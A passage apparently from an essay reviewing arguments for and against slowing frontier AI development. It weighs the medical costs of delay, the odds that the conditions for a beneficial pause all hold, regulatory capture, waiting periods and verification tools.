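The harm from slowing down is much more certain than the benefit. If AI can speed up medicine as much as Amodei expects, people who would otherwise have lived will die during a delay. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that medicine could cure a few years later.

A delay is worthwhile only if the danger is large, researchers use the time well, less careful rivals don't overtake the developers who wait, and governments don't abuse their new powers. If these conditions are independent and each is 70 percent likely, the chance that all four hold is only 24 percent. Without a measured value for a month of safety research, advocates of delay can't show that the benefit when all four hold outweighs the losses when they don't. An agency with the power to block training might also remain after it is no longer needed.

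Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who also fear regulatory capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unrestrained race is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it.

These arguments are strong against an open-ended slowdown by one company or country, but weaker against a waiting period, which does little harm if progress is slow. The AI Futures Project adds that the United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. IFP also argues that unprepared governments may respond to a serious incident with something cruder, such as a ban on new data centers. Verification tools are even harder to object to, since they don't slow development by themselves. But they would make a slowdown easier to impose, and someone who expects governments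 to misuse that power could reasonably see this as a drawback.
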